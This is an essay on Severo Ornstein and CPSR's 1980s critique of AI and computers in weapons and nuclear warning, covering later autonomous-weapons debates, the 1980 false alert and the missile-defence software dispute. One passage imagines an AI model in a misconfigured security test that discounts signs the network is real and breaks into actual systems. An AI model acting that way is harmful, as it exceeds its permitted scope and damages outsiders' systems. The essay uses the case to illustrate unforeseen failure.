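# Severo Ornstein, CPSR and later debates on military AI

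## Who Ornstein was and what CPSR opposed

Severo Ornstein (born 1930), an American computer engineer, designed much of the special hardware for the first nodes of the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded research network from which the internet grew. The Computer History Museum in California ranks him among the leading hardware designers of his generation. In the early 1980s he founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a US membership organisation that lasted until 2013. Its members warned against relying on computers in nuclear weapons systems and, soon afterwards, against using artificial intelligence in them. Ornstein's reputation mattered to CPSR because its members asked the public to trust them as people who built computers and knew how they failed.

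### Ornstein's career

Ornstein took a geology degree at Harvard and was interpreting oil-exploration records in Pittsburgh when a colleague taught him to program. He wrote his first programs on paper for a machine hundreds of miles away. In 1955 he joined MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to work on SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence system in which computers tracked aircraft by radar and helped direct interceptors. In his memoir *Computing in the Middle Ages*, Ornstein (2002) recalls that the laboratory gave him the specification for "crosstelling", the exchange of messages that handed an aircraft over from one centre's computer to the next. He knew nothing about air defence, and the assignment made him fear for his children's future.

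SAGE also gave him early lessons in how large systems fail. One night a janitor's broom hit an emergency button and cut the power to the whole experimental centre, so technicians replaced the buttons with recessed ones. More seriously, Ornstein believed that SAGE would have "failed utterly" if an enemy had jammed its radars, but no enemy ever tried, so this was never tested. CPSR's members later emphasised the same problem with missile defence, which nobody could test under the conditions of a real attack.

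After some years building small laboratory computers for medical researchers, Ornstein moved in 1967 to Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the Massachusetts firm that won the contract for the ARPANET. Each site on the network received a small computer called an Interface Message Processor, or IMP, which handled the network's traffic so that the site's own machine did not have to. Ornstein designed the circuits that connected the IMP to the local computers and the telephone lines. His team also fitted the IMP with a watchdog timer, which restarted it if its program stopped resetting the timer at regular intervals.

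The IMP was a modified Honeywell 516, which BBN had chosen partly because it seemed a mature product with the faults already worked out. In the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Severo Ornstein* (1990), Ornstein says the machine would run perfectly for three or four days and then stop for no visible reason. The fault was too rare to catch on an oscilloscope, so the engineers built extra hardware to exercise the suspect circuit many times faster than normal use would. With the room lights off, they could then make out a faint trace of the failure. The cause was a design error, a mistake in what a system was built or told to do rather than the breakdown of a part, and Honeywell had to correct it in every machine of the type. Earlier customers had never sent the 516 enough traffic to expose it.

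Ornstein led the design of BBN's next machine, the Pluribus, which was about as good at surviving breakdowns as any machine could then be. Several processors shared the work of one IMP and tested one another. They could vote to cut off a faulty processor, and could also reload and restart each other. The machine was designed so that no single failure, short of a total loss of power, would stop it for long. A doubtful visitor tested this by walking along the racks and flicking the main power switches on and off. The Pluribus paused and then resumed. The pause lasted a few seconds according to the memoir, and about a minute according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Severo Ornstein* (2015). The demonstration was impressive, but it showed only one kind of reliability. Processors that check each other can expel a broken one, but those checks won't reveal a mistake in an instruction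 they all follow.

By the mid-1970s BBN was doing more military work, some of it classified, and Ornstein did not want to take part. In 1976 he left for the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), the laboratory where much of the modern personal computer took shape. According to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020), a history of CPSR's first decade, computer scientists knew PARC as a place to do research without pressure to seek Pentagon money. There Ornstein helped lead the team that built the Dorado, a powerful personal computer, and created Mockingbird, a program for writing musical scores, with a student, John Maxwell.

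Mockingbird also gives a fair idea of what he thought of artificial intelligence. He had seen too many people fail to get a program to infer a score from raw keystrokes, so he and Maxwell built tools that let a musician do the job with the computer's help. He told the Charles Babbage Institute that AI was the only interesting part of computer science, but that researchers had promised things they must have known they could not deliver, in order to get funding. He knew about reliability from his own engineering work, but he had only observed AI from close by and had never worked in the field. His predictions about his own line of work were not always right either. When he first read the government's request for a computer network, he told his boss that they could probably build it but that he couldn't see what anyone would want it for.

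### From a message at PARC to an organisation

Ornstein had opposed the Vietnam War, and used to tease his boss at BBN that he would pin an anti-war badge on a colonel at the Pentagon. But like most engineers, he rarely discussed politics at work until Ronald Reagan was elected in 1980. Ornstein thought that neither the new president nor the Soviet leadership understood what nuclear weapons would do, and that either side might blunder into using them. In October 1981, provoked by remarks from Secretary of State Alexander Haig (whom the memoir wrongly calls Secretary of Defense), he sent a message over PARC's internal network describing his fears and announcing a discussion list.

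Colleagues replied at once, some of them angrily. Those who shared his worry began to meet, and researchers and graduate students from nearby Stanford joined them. Ornstein did not want to found an organisation at first, because he expected overhead and wasted effort. He told the Charles Babbage Institute that he changed his mind because computing was closely tied to the arms race, and because the public saw computer people as wizards of a sort and might listen to them when it would not listen to a shoe salesman. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group that campaigned against nuclear war, had already shown how a profession could use its expertise in this way, and the new group copied its structure of local chapters.

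Accounts give different founding dates for CPSR because they use different events. The mailing list and first discussions date from 1981, the year Finn and DuPont use. The name dates from a meeting in Palo Alto in the summer of 1982, which fits Ornstein's recollection that the organisation formed the year after his message. The founders registered CPSR as a non-profit corporation in early 1983, and opened an office and started a newsletter in the same months. If a biographical note gives 1980, its author has most likely confused the date of the founding with that of the election that prompted it.

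In 1982 Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, circulated a general statement that the members had argued over at their meetings. In it they said they were worried about the effect of computers on society and "particularly alarmed" by the part computers played in the threat of nuclear war. CPSR also told newspaper readers that a computer failure, a human mistake or both together could start such a war by accident. This fear was reasonable at the time, since American warning computers had reported nonexistent Soviet missiles two years earlier. It concerned the ordinary computers of the day and did not depend on artificial intelligence.

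### The two programmes

CPSR is best known for opposing two programmes, both of which came after this. President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, soon known as Star Wars, in a speech on 23 March 1983, calling for long-term research towards eliminating the threat from strategic nuclear missiles. The planners had in mind a system that would detect a Soviet attack and destroy the missiles in flight, with very little time for anyone to make decisions. The Pentagon set up a separate office to run the programme. Finn and DuPont put its cost at $22 billion over eight years, while estimates in the 1980s for a working system ran from $400 billion to $800 billion.

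The Strategic Computing Initiative was a separate and much smaller programme, though the similar names confused people. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon agency that had paid for the ARPANET, set out the programme in *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983. Its managers wanted to create a new generation of "machine intelligence" that could see, understand speech, plan and reason, and to prove it on military problems. They expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. The programme had cost about $1 billion when it ended in 1993.

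DARPA justified the expense with a story about a radar. In a recent conflict, one side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side owned the same model and worked out how to defeat it by sending four aircraft in a group that split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the midpoint between them until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but the forces in the field could not reprogram the radar and had to wait several days for new software from home. The planners concluded that the armed forces needed computers that could adapt to situations their designers had not foreseen.

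DARPA chose three projects to draw the technology forward:

- an autonomous vehicle, which would use machine vision to find its own way across terrain;
- a "pilot's associate", an assistant for aircrew who had more information coming at them than they could absorb;
- a battle management system for a naval carrier group, to help commanders and their staffs assess a situation and plan.

Two of the three military applications were meant to assist people, and none was a nuclear weapon. The applications were to get $48 million of the $295 million planned for the first three years, while more than half of the total was for the underlying technology. Finn and DuPont report that DARPA's managers saw the applications as a way to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. On this view, Strategic Computing was mainly a way to fund computer science, which helps explain why so many researchers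 supported it.

CPSR's members still had grounds for taking the military side seriously. In the plan's introduction, DARPA looked forward to "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out reconnaissance and attack missions. DARPA also gave defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme case of the need for machine intelligence, because events would move so fast that the military would probably have to place "almost complete reliance" on automated systems, just where the decisions were hardest to predict. That passage is the clearest link between the two programmes, and it connects CPSR's older worry about nuclear war with its newer one about AI. Ornstein and two colleagues answered in 1984 that an intelligent machine would also meet situations its designers had not foreseen.

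So CPSR did not start as a campaign against military AI. In Finn and DuPont's chronology, the group had its mailing list, name and incorporation before either announcement. They write that it originally set out to limit computers in nuclear and "AI-enabled" weapons, which fairly describes its position by 1984 but not its origins.

### Whose arguments they were

Because Ornstein started the group, later writers tend to credit him with its ideas, but in the 1990 interview he calls himself the founder at one point and "one of the founders" at another. He served as chairman for several years, and he and his wife Laura Gould, also a computer scientist, did much of the work of running CPSR and raising money for it. They had planned to move to Europe when he retired from PARC in 1983, but stayed because nobody else was available to keep the organisation going.

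Several people developed CPSR's ideas. Smith, a philosophically minded colleague at PARC, supplied the theory. In his 1985 essay *The Limits of Correctness*, he asked what it means to prove that a program is correct, and his answer underlies much of what CPSR said about missile defence. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at PARC who studied how people actually use machines, was one of the two directors of the Palo Alto chapter. According to Finn and DuPont, she often led the internal argument over whether CPSR should oppose military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Smith favoured the technical case, which was mostly the one CPSR made in public. Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, studied the computers in nuclear warning and command systems most closely.

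Ornstein, Smith and Suchman are all named on the 1984 critique of Strategic Computing. Nothing in the record shows who wrote which part, so it is safest to attribute its arguments to all three. Ornstein describes it as a paper that he "and a couple of other people" wrote. When asked about AI, he referred his interviewer to the papers of David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, because Parnas put the case "far better than I". Parnas was an ally but did not share all of CPSR's objections, so his arguments are not CPSR's, although the group circulated them.

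### Anticipation and influence

Some of what CPSR's members wrote in the 1980s closely resembles later writing about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. The earlier date shows only that CPSR anticipated the later argument. Showing influence requires evidence of a connection, such as a later author who cites the earlier work, a member who takes the idea to a new organisation, or an official who changes position and gives CPSR's case as the reason.

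The evidence for CPSR's influence varies in strength. Its influence on privacy is clear, because leading members went on to found privacy advocacy groups. Finn and DuPont also credit the group's analysis with making the FBI drop a planned upgrade of its national crime database, but they cite a 1991 message from CPSR's own president, who was not a neutral source. Ornstein liked to think that CPSR had helped to limit the missile defence project, but added that the project's cost and failed experiments had probably done far more.

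Similar arguments about autonomous weapons are even weaker evidence of Ornstein's influence. DARPA published its hopes for self-directing attack vehicles in 1983, and anyone who had worked with computers could have read them and raised the same objection without having heard of Ornstein.

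## Can computers be trusted to control weapons?

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published "Strategic Computing", their critique of DARPA's programme, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1984. Two months later they made the case to computer scientists in *Communications of the ACM*, and *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted that version. In it they objected to relying on automated decisions in critical military situations, because DARPA was hoping for reliability where "there may simply be no way to achieve it". They said they did not oppose military projects as such or question the power of AI.

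### The argument of 1984

The case rests on five premises:

- Any computer system can act wrongly in a situation that its designers did not foresee.
- Systems that use AI are no exception.
- War produces such situations.
- Nobody can reproduce them all in a test.
- A wrong action with powerful weapons may do irreversible harm before anyone can correct it.

The three concluded that computers should not make such decisions. In the *Bulletin*, as Finn and DuPont quote it, they called the problem a "fundamental limit on their reliability" and argued against using AI systems "in situations of potentially devastating consequence".

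The premise about testing, unlike the others, does not come from the 1985 version. CPSR made this point about missile defence, and Finn and DuPont cite a training packet that the group wrote for its speakers in 1987, so it is safer to credit the premise to CPSR than to these three authors. The argument needs it because a designer could otherwise reply that enough testing would reveal the surprises.

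Ornstein, Smith and Suchman gave AI the most attention. DARPA was counting on expert systems, which apply knowledge collected from human specialists, but they thought that specialist knowledge was not enough. If you give a friend directions to your house, you don't mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres. Your friend will use a lifetime of experience to deal with those, and nobody can predict which part of that experience will matter. They concluded that nobody could write it all down for a machine. The expert systems of the time lacked the common sense "of even a small child", so they might react bizarrely to an unexpected event.

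They traced the danger of irreversible harm to three changes in warfare. Weapons had become more powerful. Planners were further from the fighting, in time and distance, so they depended on large, indirect systems of command. Events moved faster, which left less time to stop a miscalculation from spreading. By then, the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other in under an hour.

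The three overreached on one point. They told readers that DARPA meant automatic systems to include "the control of strategic weapons", and quoted its passage on missile defence as proof. But that passage concerns shooting down incoming missiles, not launching one's own, and DARPA offered it as an example of what worried commanders. A defensive system that fired by mistake could still frighten the other side into attacking, which is a serious risk, but most readers would have pictured computers launching the attack themselves.

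### Two kinds of reliability

Ornstein's work had shown him that a very dependable machine can still do the wrong thing. His team at BBN had guarded the Pluribus against the failure of any one part, and it restarted after a guest flicked its power switches. In his oral history for the Computer History Museum, he recalls that the team told visitors, "You can do any single thing to it, but just one at a time."

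In another of his BBN stories, no part was broken. The company looked after the telephone lines that connected users' terminals to the ARPANET, and a computer tested them by dialling each terminal from a table of numbers. One line seemed not to be working. When the engineers listened in, they heard a man say "Hello?", then the computer's beep, then the man saying "Oh, it's you again, is it?" before he hung up. His private number had got into the table, and the computer had been ringing him repeatedly.

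Extra processors would not have helped the man, since they would all have dialled the same number. The engineers found the mistake by listening to the line and understanding what they heard. Ornstein says it was fortunate that only one man suffered and that the error "didn't down an airplane or something".

The fault in the Honeywell 516 also came from its designers' assumption that a circuit sampling an outside signal would always settle on yes or no by the computer's next clock tick. Very occasionally it did not, and the machine behaved erratically. The fix was to wait one tick longer, which made failure extremely unlikely but, as Ornstein says, was not an absolute solution. These stories support the premise that designers cannot foresee everything, but they don't show how often a weapon would meet an unforeseen situation, or whether a person in its place would do better.

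### Would people do better?

The argument needs that comparison because people also act wrongly in situations they did not expect. The fallibility of computers is a reason to keep them out of a decision only if somebody else would make it better. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman never stated this premise, and they wavered over it. They wrote that reliable decisions might be impossible "with computers or with humans", which gives no reason to prefer humans. Yet they also credited people's "judgement and common sense" with stopping false alerts from leading to a real attack. In one such case, an operator loaded a training tape by mistake, the warning system treated the exercise as a real attack, and other people recognised the alert as false.

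They added that "so far" there had always been enough time for people to step in. The false alerts therefore show that people can correct a machine when they have some minutes to think and other information to check, but not whether they can when a decision has to be made in seconds.

The three did not propose giving those decisions to a person. They called the nuclear confrontation "a profoundly human political problem" and thought that the search for military superiority through new technology had created it. So they recommended that people keep the decisions for which there is time, and that governments stop building forces that leave no time. Computer scientists could speak with authority about the first recommendation, but the second was a case for arms control, and their expertise gave them no special authority on whether the Soviet Union would agree to it.

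### How the programme's defenders replied

CPSR's main target was Robert Cooper, DARPA's director. In their history *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman (2002) describe the group's criticisms and Cooper's defence of his programme at some length, but record no direct reply from him to CPSR. He and the programme's other supporters were addressing Congress, the armed services and fellow computer scientists. Four of their arguments nevertheless bear on the 1984 case.

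**People also make mistakes.** This reply challenges the unstated premise, and Cooper made it in April 1984, before the *Bulletin* article appeared. He and other officials were telling a Senate committee about lasers that would destroy Soviet missiles soon after launch. They acknowledged that the White House might not have time to decide and that a computer might have to. Senator Joseph Biden asked them to suppose that the president made a mistake. "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake," Cooper answered. Biden retorted that Cooper had convinced him to think Cooper was the wrong man to run the programme.

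CPSR reprinted the exchange as evidence that officials believed computers could correct human judgement. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cooper was talking about missile defence, not Strategic Computing, and Roland and Shiman report that he was irritated by the questioning and did not himself believe missile defence would work. He was right that presidents make mistakes, but he did not explain how to prevent a computer's mistakes. A design error also spreads further than one person's lapse, because every copy of the system contains it.

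DARPA's planners argued that combat was too fast and complex for people to manage without better computers. They accepted that existing computers were too inflexible for unpredictable battles, so commanders had to rely on people. The three critics answered that military technology had created the speed in the first place. This is fair as history, but it doesn't help a ship's captain respond to an incoming missile. The argument from speed is strong where a person cannot react in time and a mistake would do limited damage, but it is much weaker for nuclear forces, where a mistake could be catastrophic and governments can still choose to give themselves more time.

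Mark Stefik (1985), in *Strategic computing at DARPA*, judged the programme "basically sound", though perhaps too tightly scheduled and troubled by "problems of definition". His criticisms concern a research plan, and a sound research plan does not commit anyone to letting a machine fire. Finn and DuPont count Stefik among the supporters who saw a chance to change computer science for generations. Many researchers had less idealistic motives. One told a conference in 1985 that the programme had already succeeded, because "We've got the money."

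The distinction was real, but DARPA's salesmanship blurred it. According to Roland and Shiman, Cooper insisted on describing the work to generals and Congress as products such as robot tanks. The historians write that officers saw walking war machines in the plan, just as CPSR did, and approved. CPSR's opposition raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon. The autonomous vehicle and the pilot's associate did not succeed as integrated AI systems, so the programme ended without a real test of the critics' fears.

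**Rivals will build the systems anyway.** This argument persuaded Congress when the rival was Japan, whose government had announced a "Fifth Generation" of intelligent computers. Cooper visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path, but he still presented them as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. Even with a more convincing rival, the argument does not rebut the premises about reliability, because an enemy's untrustworthy weapon does not make one's own trustworthy. The enemy's weapon may, however, make it more dangerous to go without one, and the 1985 article's only answer to that is its appeal for a political solution.

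The most damaging technical doubts came from inside the defence establishment. In December 1984, the same month as the *Bulletin* article, a Pentagon advisory board endorsed DARPA's applications over the reservations of two members. Robert Everett, who had played a key part in SAGE, the project on which Ornstein started his career, thought that the armed forces mainly needed to understand their problems better. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ripe. Both men objected that AI was not ready, which progress could change. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman also made a claim about every computer system, however advanced.

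### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Roland and Shiman report that CPSR's members raised concerns beyond reliability, asking who would program a robot tank's rules of engagement and what computer would detect women and children in its path. Similar questions arose again in 2013, when a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a treaty on autonomous weapons.

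Unpredictability remained part of the case against autonomous weapons. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which is not a member of the campaign, recommended that states prohibit those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Campaigners added arguments that the 1984 critique had not developed. They doubted that a machine could apply the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. They also asked who would answer for an unlawful killing that no person had intended. And they held that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, even if the machine never makes an error.

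That last argument differs in kind from Ornstein's, because no improvement in engineering could answer it. The demand for meaningful human control, which the British organisation Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013, is closer to the CPSR tradition. It also addresses a weakness in the 1984 case, because it requires a person who understands the particular attack and has a real chance to stop it, not just one who is present.

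The roboticist Ronald Arkin put the opposing case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). A robot need not shoot first to protect itself, and it feels neither panic nor a desire for revenge, so Arkin argued that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. His argument is a more careful version of Cooper's reply that people make mistakes, and he is right to compare machines with actual soldiers instead of ideal ones. But a robot's restraint would spare civilians only if the robot could recognise them in conditions its designers had not foreseen, an ability that CPSR doubted.

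Suchman is the one clear personal link between the 1984 critique and this later movement. She joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and other scholars had founded in 2009. In April 2016 she told a UN meeting of experts in Geneva that distinguishing a legitimate target from a civilian requires an awareness of the situation that designers cannot fully specify in advance. This is recognisably the argument about the friend's directions, applied to the law. It shows that one of the critique's three authors carried the idea forward, but not that the campaign took its case from CPSR or that Ornstein himself had any influence on it.

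Governments have held the main talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members work by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. In 2023 its members told their group of experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons and set the review conference of November 2026 as the final deadline. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations in New York. The vote showed wide support for continuing the discussion, but it did not show agreement on a ban.

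The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, revised in January 2023, does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision, where the argument that people react too slowly is strongest. It also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. CPSR's members would have recognised the concern but doubted that testers could anticipate what a real enemy would do.

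### Whether better AI answers the argument

Ornstein's low opinion of AI has not held up. He complained that the field had been "full of false promises and hype", and in 1990 he still thought it had made little progress. The 1985 article cites machine translation as a promise that researchers had failed to keep, but millions of people now use it every day. A present-day language model can also suggest what to do about a fallen tree on the way to a friend's house, although nobody wrote a rule for fallen trees. The three were right that programmers could not write common sense down, but developers have since given systems a good deal of it by training them on enormous quantities of text.

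This progress weakens the reason they gave for preferring people, but not the more general premise that any system can go wrong in a situation its designers did not foresee. For example, engineers running a security test might tell a capable AI model that it is attacking a simulated network, when a mistake in the set-up has connected the model to the internet. The model may come across signs that the computers are real. If it gives those signs too little weight and carries on, it will break into somebody's actual system.

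When the operator loaded the training tape, a warning system treated an exercise as real. Here a far more capable system would mistake a real situation for an exercise, despite having the relevant information, which an expert system might have lacked. As with the tape, a person would have made the original mistake.

This imagined case only illustrates why greater intelligence need not remove the problem Ornstein described. It cannot establish how often such models fail, and a human tester given the same false assurance might break in too. Ornstein's claim about reliability did not depend on AI staying weak, but his confidence in people partly did. Defending that confidence today requires evidence about how people and machines perform at the same task, with the same information and time to decide.

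## Computer error and nuclear war

CPSR's 1982 newspaper advertisement, which Finn and DuPont quote, blamed computer failure and human error, "singly or in combination", for the risk of accidental nuclear war. This covers three dangers: warning computers may report an attack that is not happening, people may believe the report and order a launch, or a government may have let a machine respond without a human order. A measure that addresses one danger may not address the others. For example, a rule that only the president may order a launch does not prevent a false alert, and does little to help a president who believes it.

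Alan Borning began working on the problem in a graduate seminar at the University of Washington in the autumn of 1982, and later thanked Ornstein and other CPSR members for their help. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) reached a narrower conclusion than the advertisement had. He worried more about several things going wrong together during an international crisis, with each side reacting to the other's alerts, than about an isolated computer fault or operator's mistake, which he thought was probably not a primary risk.

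### The false alert of 3 June 1980

At 1.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) near Omaha, Nebraska, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, the command that ran the warning system from inside a Colorado mountain, and were told it had no sign of a launch. SAC's screens cleared. Then they showed land-based missiles coming from the Soviet Union, and a display at the Pentagon's command centre showed submarine-launched missiles.

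SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their B-52s and told them to start the engines, so the aircraft could get away before any warheads landed. About 100 crews did so. Missile crews went on higher alert, and in Hawaii the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off, ready to pass messages to warships.

Meanwhile the top duty officers at the three centres held a Threat Assessment Conference, one step below the conference that brings in the president. They had good reason to doubt the warning, since NORAD itself saw no attack, the numbers on the screens followed no logical pattern, and the command posts were receiving different information. They cancelled the alert three minutes and twelve seconds after it began.

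NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would recur. It did on the afternoon of 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Investigators traced the fault to one chip in a computer that passed NORAD's results to the other centres. To check that the lines were working, this computer constantly sent filler messages in the same format as an attack report, with a zero for the number of missiles detected. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros.

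The designers had left out the standard checks that let a receiver spot a corrupted message. Borning called this "a grave oversight", and the alert therefore resulted from a design error as well as a breakdown. The Future of Life Institute's *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* gives the price of the chip as 46 cents. It also reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, received a 3 a.m. telephone call that night telling him a large attack was under way. Borning, who relied mainly on a Senate report, does not mention the call.

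### What the cross-checks prove

The Senate report, by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, makes the best short case for the existing system. They wrote that false alerts would happen again and that the country would have to depend on the "collective judgment" of the staff on duty to recognise them. *‘Launch On Warning’* (Schaefer, 1981) quotes the passage but is otherwise hostile to the Pentagon. Borning did not dispute that people had caught the error. He thought the United States had been "nowhere near to launching its missiles" in either June 1980 or November 1979, when the training tape set off a six-minute alert and ten fighters took off.

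Some invented numbers show why officers were right to be sceptical. Suppose that a real attack comes on 1 day in 100,000, that the sensors catch 99% of attacks, and that false alerts come on 1 day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days there will be about one real attack and 100 false alerts. The chance that a given alert is real is then

(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. The sensors hardly ever miss an attack, yet 99 alerts in 100 are false, simply because attacks are so rare.

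NORAD's procedures called for a second kind of sensor, since radar had to confirm what the satellites detected. If the second sensor has the same record as the first and the two fail independently, both will give a false alert on the same day only once in a million days, and an alert from both will be real about 91% of the time. Almost all of that improvement depends on independence. In June 1980, SAC and the Pentagon both had missiles on their screens, but one faulty computer was feeding both, so the second screen was no confirmation. Borning gives a worse example from the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a fire in a single cable tray in 1975 knocked out many safety systems that were supposed to back each other up.

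If a crisis raises the chance of an attack on a given day to 1 in 1,000, an alert from the single sensor is real about half the time. Officers would then be right to take it more seriously than in peacetime, even though the chip is just as likely to fail. Borning expected officers in a crisis to be less willing to blame the computer and more likely to make mistakes themselves.

The alerts of 1979 and 1980 are good evidence that people can catch a false alert in peacetime, when they have a few minutes and their sources disagree, but poor evidence of what would happen in a crisis. The United States had never called the conference that would include the president, and as far as the public knew, the American and Soviet systems had never both been on high alert at once. Even the equipment for that conference was unfamiliar. When the writer Daniel Ford asked the general in charge of NORAD's combat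 operations to demonstrate the special telephone to the Pentagon, nothing happened, because the general did not know that he needed to dial 0 for the operator.

The small number of incidents also does not prove much. If each serious false alert had a one-in-ten chance of causing disaster (another invented number), a dozen in a row would still pass safely more than a quarter of the time.

Borning also worried about how Soviet observers might interpret 100 bombers starting their engines. If they raised their own alert in response, the Americans would have a real reason for alarm. Pentagon officials said they had seen no rise in Soviet readiness in June 1980, but when reporters asked an assistant secretary of defense whether alerts could escalate this way, he replied, "I'm going to duck that question."

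False alarms could be more dangerous when they coincided. On one night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet on the move. The supposed jets were swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had broken down and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

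Borning could find no record of a Soviet false alert. One had occurred in September 1983, when satellites reported American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. His decision supports the senators' faith in human judgement, but it also shows how much could depend on who was on duty.

### Why launch on warning makes errors worse

The bomber crews who started their engines in June 1980 could switch them off again. Launch on warning would have removed that chance to reverse a mistake, because nobody can recall a missile. Soviet land-based missiles needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and American radar could detect them about halfway. A president who waited for radar to confirm the satellites' report would have had at most 15 minutes to decide and get the order to the missile crews. Soviet leaders would have had 12 minutes or less after a launch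 of the American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe.

Planners considered so dangerous a policy because missiles had become accurate enough to threaten other missiles in their silos. If the threatened side launched its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived, the warheads would hit empty silos, and an enemy who expected this would have less reason to attack. The pressure was greater on the Soviet Union, which kept a larger share of its weapons on land. The United States also had submarines and bombers, which more accurate missiles did not endanger in the same way.

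Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the Pentagon, proposed a cautious version of the policy for use if American submarines ever became vulnerable. Satellites alone would detect the attack. The country would then launch about 50 unarmed missiles and arm them in flight by an encrypted command. The plan would settle everything in advance except whether a massive attack was under way, which Garwin left to the national leadership to judge. He calculated that stray signals would almost never match the code. Schaefer reports that Garwin admitted some risk of error but thought the policy morally better, because missiles assigned to it would be useless for a surprise first strike.

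Borning accepted the calculation within its limits but called it "most misleading". It covered an accidental signal, but not a leader who believed a false alert and sent the correct code. The plan also gave up confirmation by a different kind of sensor, which raises the reliability of an alert from 1% to 91% in the invented example. Soviet officers who saw 50 missiles approaching could not have known that they were unarmed.

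Officials would not say exactly what American policy was. A SAC commander testified that launch on warning was an option "we have and must maintain". Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, told Congress that American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning". Borning expected any government that adopted launch on warning to activate it only in a crisis, which would amount to admitting that the warning system was not fully reliable and then depending on it at the most dangerous time.

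Blair instead proposed withholding authority to retaliate for 24 hours after an attack. A false alert would then do little harm, since a day later everybody would know whether any warheads had landed. But Borning thought the communications needed to give the order might not survive that long, and that nobody could find out whether they would without a war.

### The dispute over missile-defence software

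The Strategic Defense Initiative would have left even less time. The system would have had to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch to destroy Soviet missiles while their engines were still burning. In June 1980, the duty officers took more than twice that long to decide that no attack was under way.

David Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 from the panel advising the missile-defence office on its battle computers. Mohr (1985) reported in the *New York Times* article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the panel's nine members earned $1,000 a day. Parnas had worked for years on software for military aircraft and remained a consultant to the Navy. He said he had resigned for technical reasons and did not object to weapons development in general.

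Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. Slightly more weight on a beam bends it slightly more, so an engineer can test some loads and calculate the rest. A program has a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change in its input can completely change its output. Programmers therefore make large programs reliable by using and correcting them. For example, the Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

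None of this would be possible with missile defence. The enemy would choose the decoys and tactics, and could damage an unpredictable part of the network. The battle would be over before anybody could correct the software, which no earlier battle would have tested. Parnas said that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded", not that such a system would certainly fail.

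Commander James Offutt, an official in the missile-defence office, conceded to Mohr that it was "probably true" that current methods would not produce reliable programs, but said the purpose of a research programme was to find better ones. He believed computer simulation would make realistic testing possible.

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who helped found AI research, conceded much less. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note kept among his files, names "Parnas and CPSR" as the opponents, so at least one leading defender had noticed the group. In a letter drafted that July, McCarthy (1985) compared the 6 to 10 million instructions that a Pentagon study expected with the 50 million lines of code in AT&T's telephone network, which he said had worked from the moment it was switched on. He added that programmers could prove parts of a program correct and simulate battles harder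 than any real one.

The comparison with telephones proves that people can build very large programs, which Parnas had not denied, but not that they can trust one before using it. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of Congress, concluded in 1988 that the telephone network had become highly dependable only after long use and modification. The telephone company also had no enemy trying to defeat its program by surprise.

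A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may leave something out. In October 1960 the American warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. A proof would not have helped, since nobody had thought of the moon when specifying what the system should do. Simulations have the same problem, because their designers include only what they have thought of.

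### Loosely connected parts and imperfect defences

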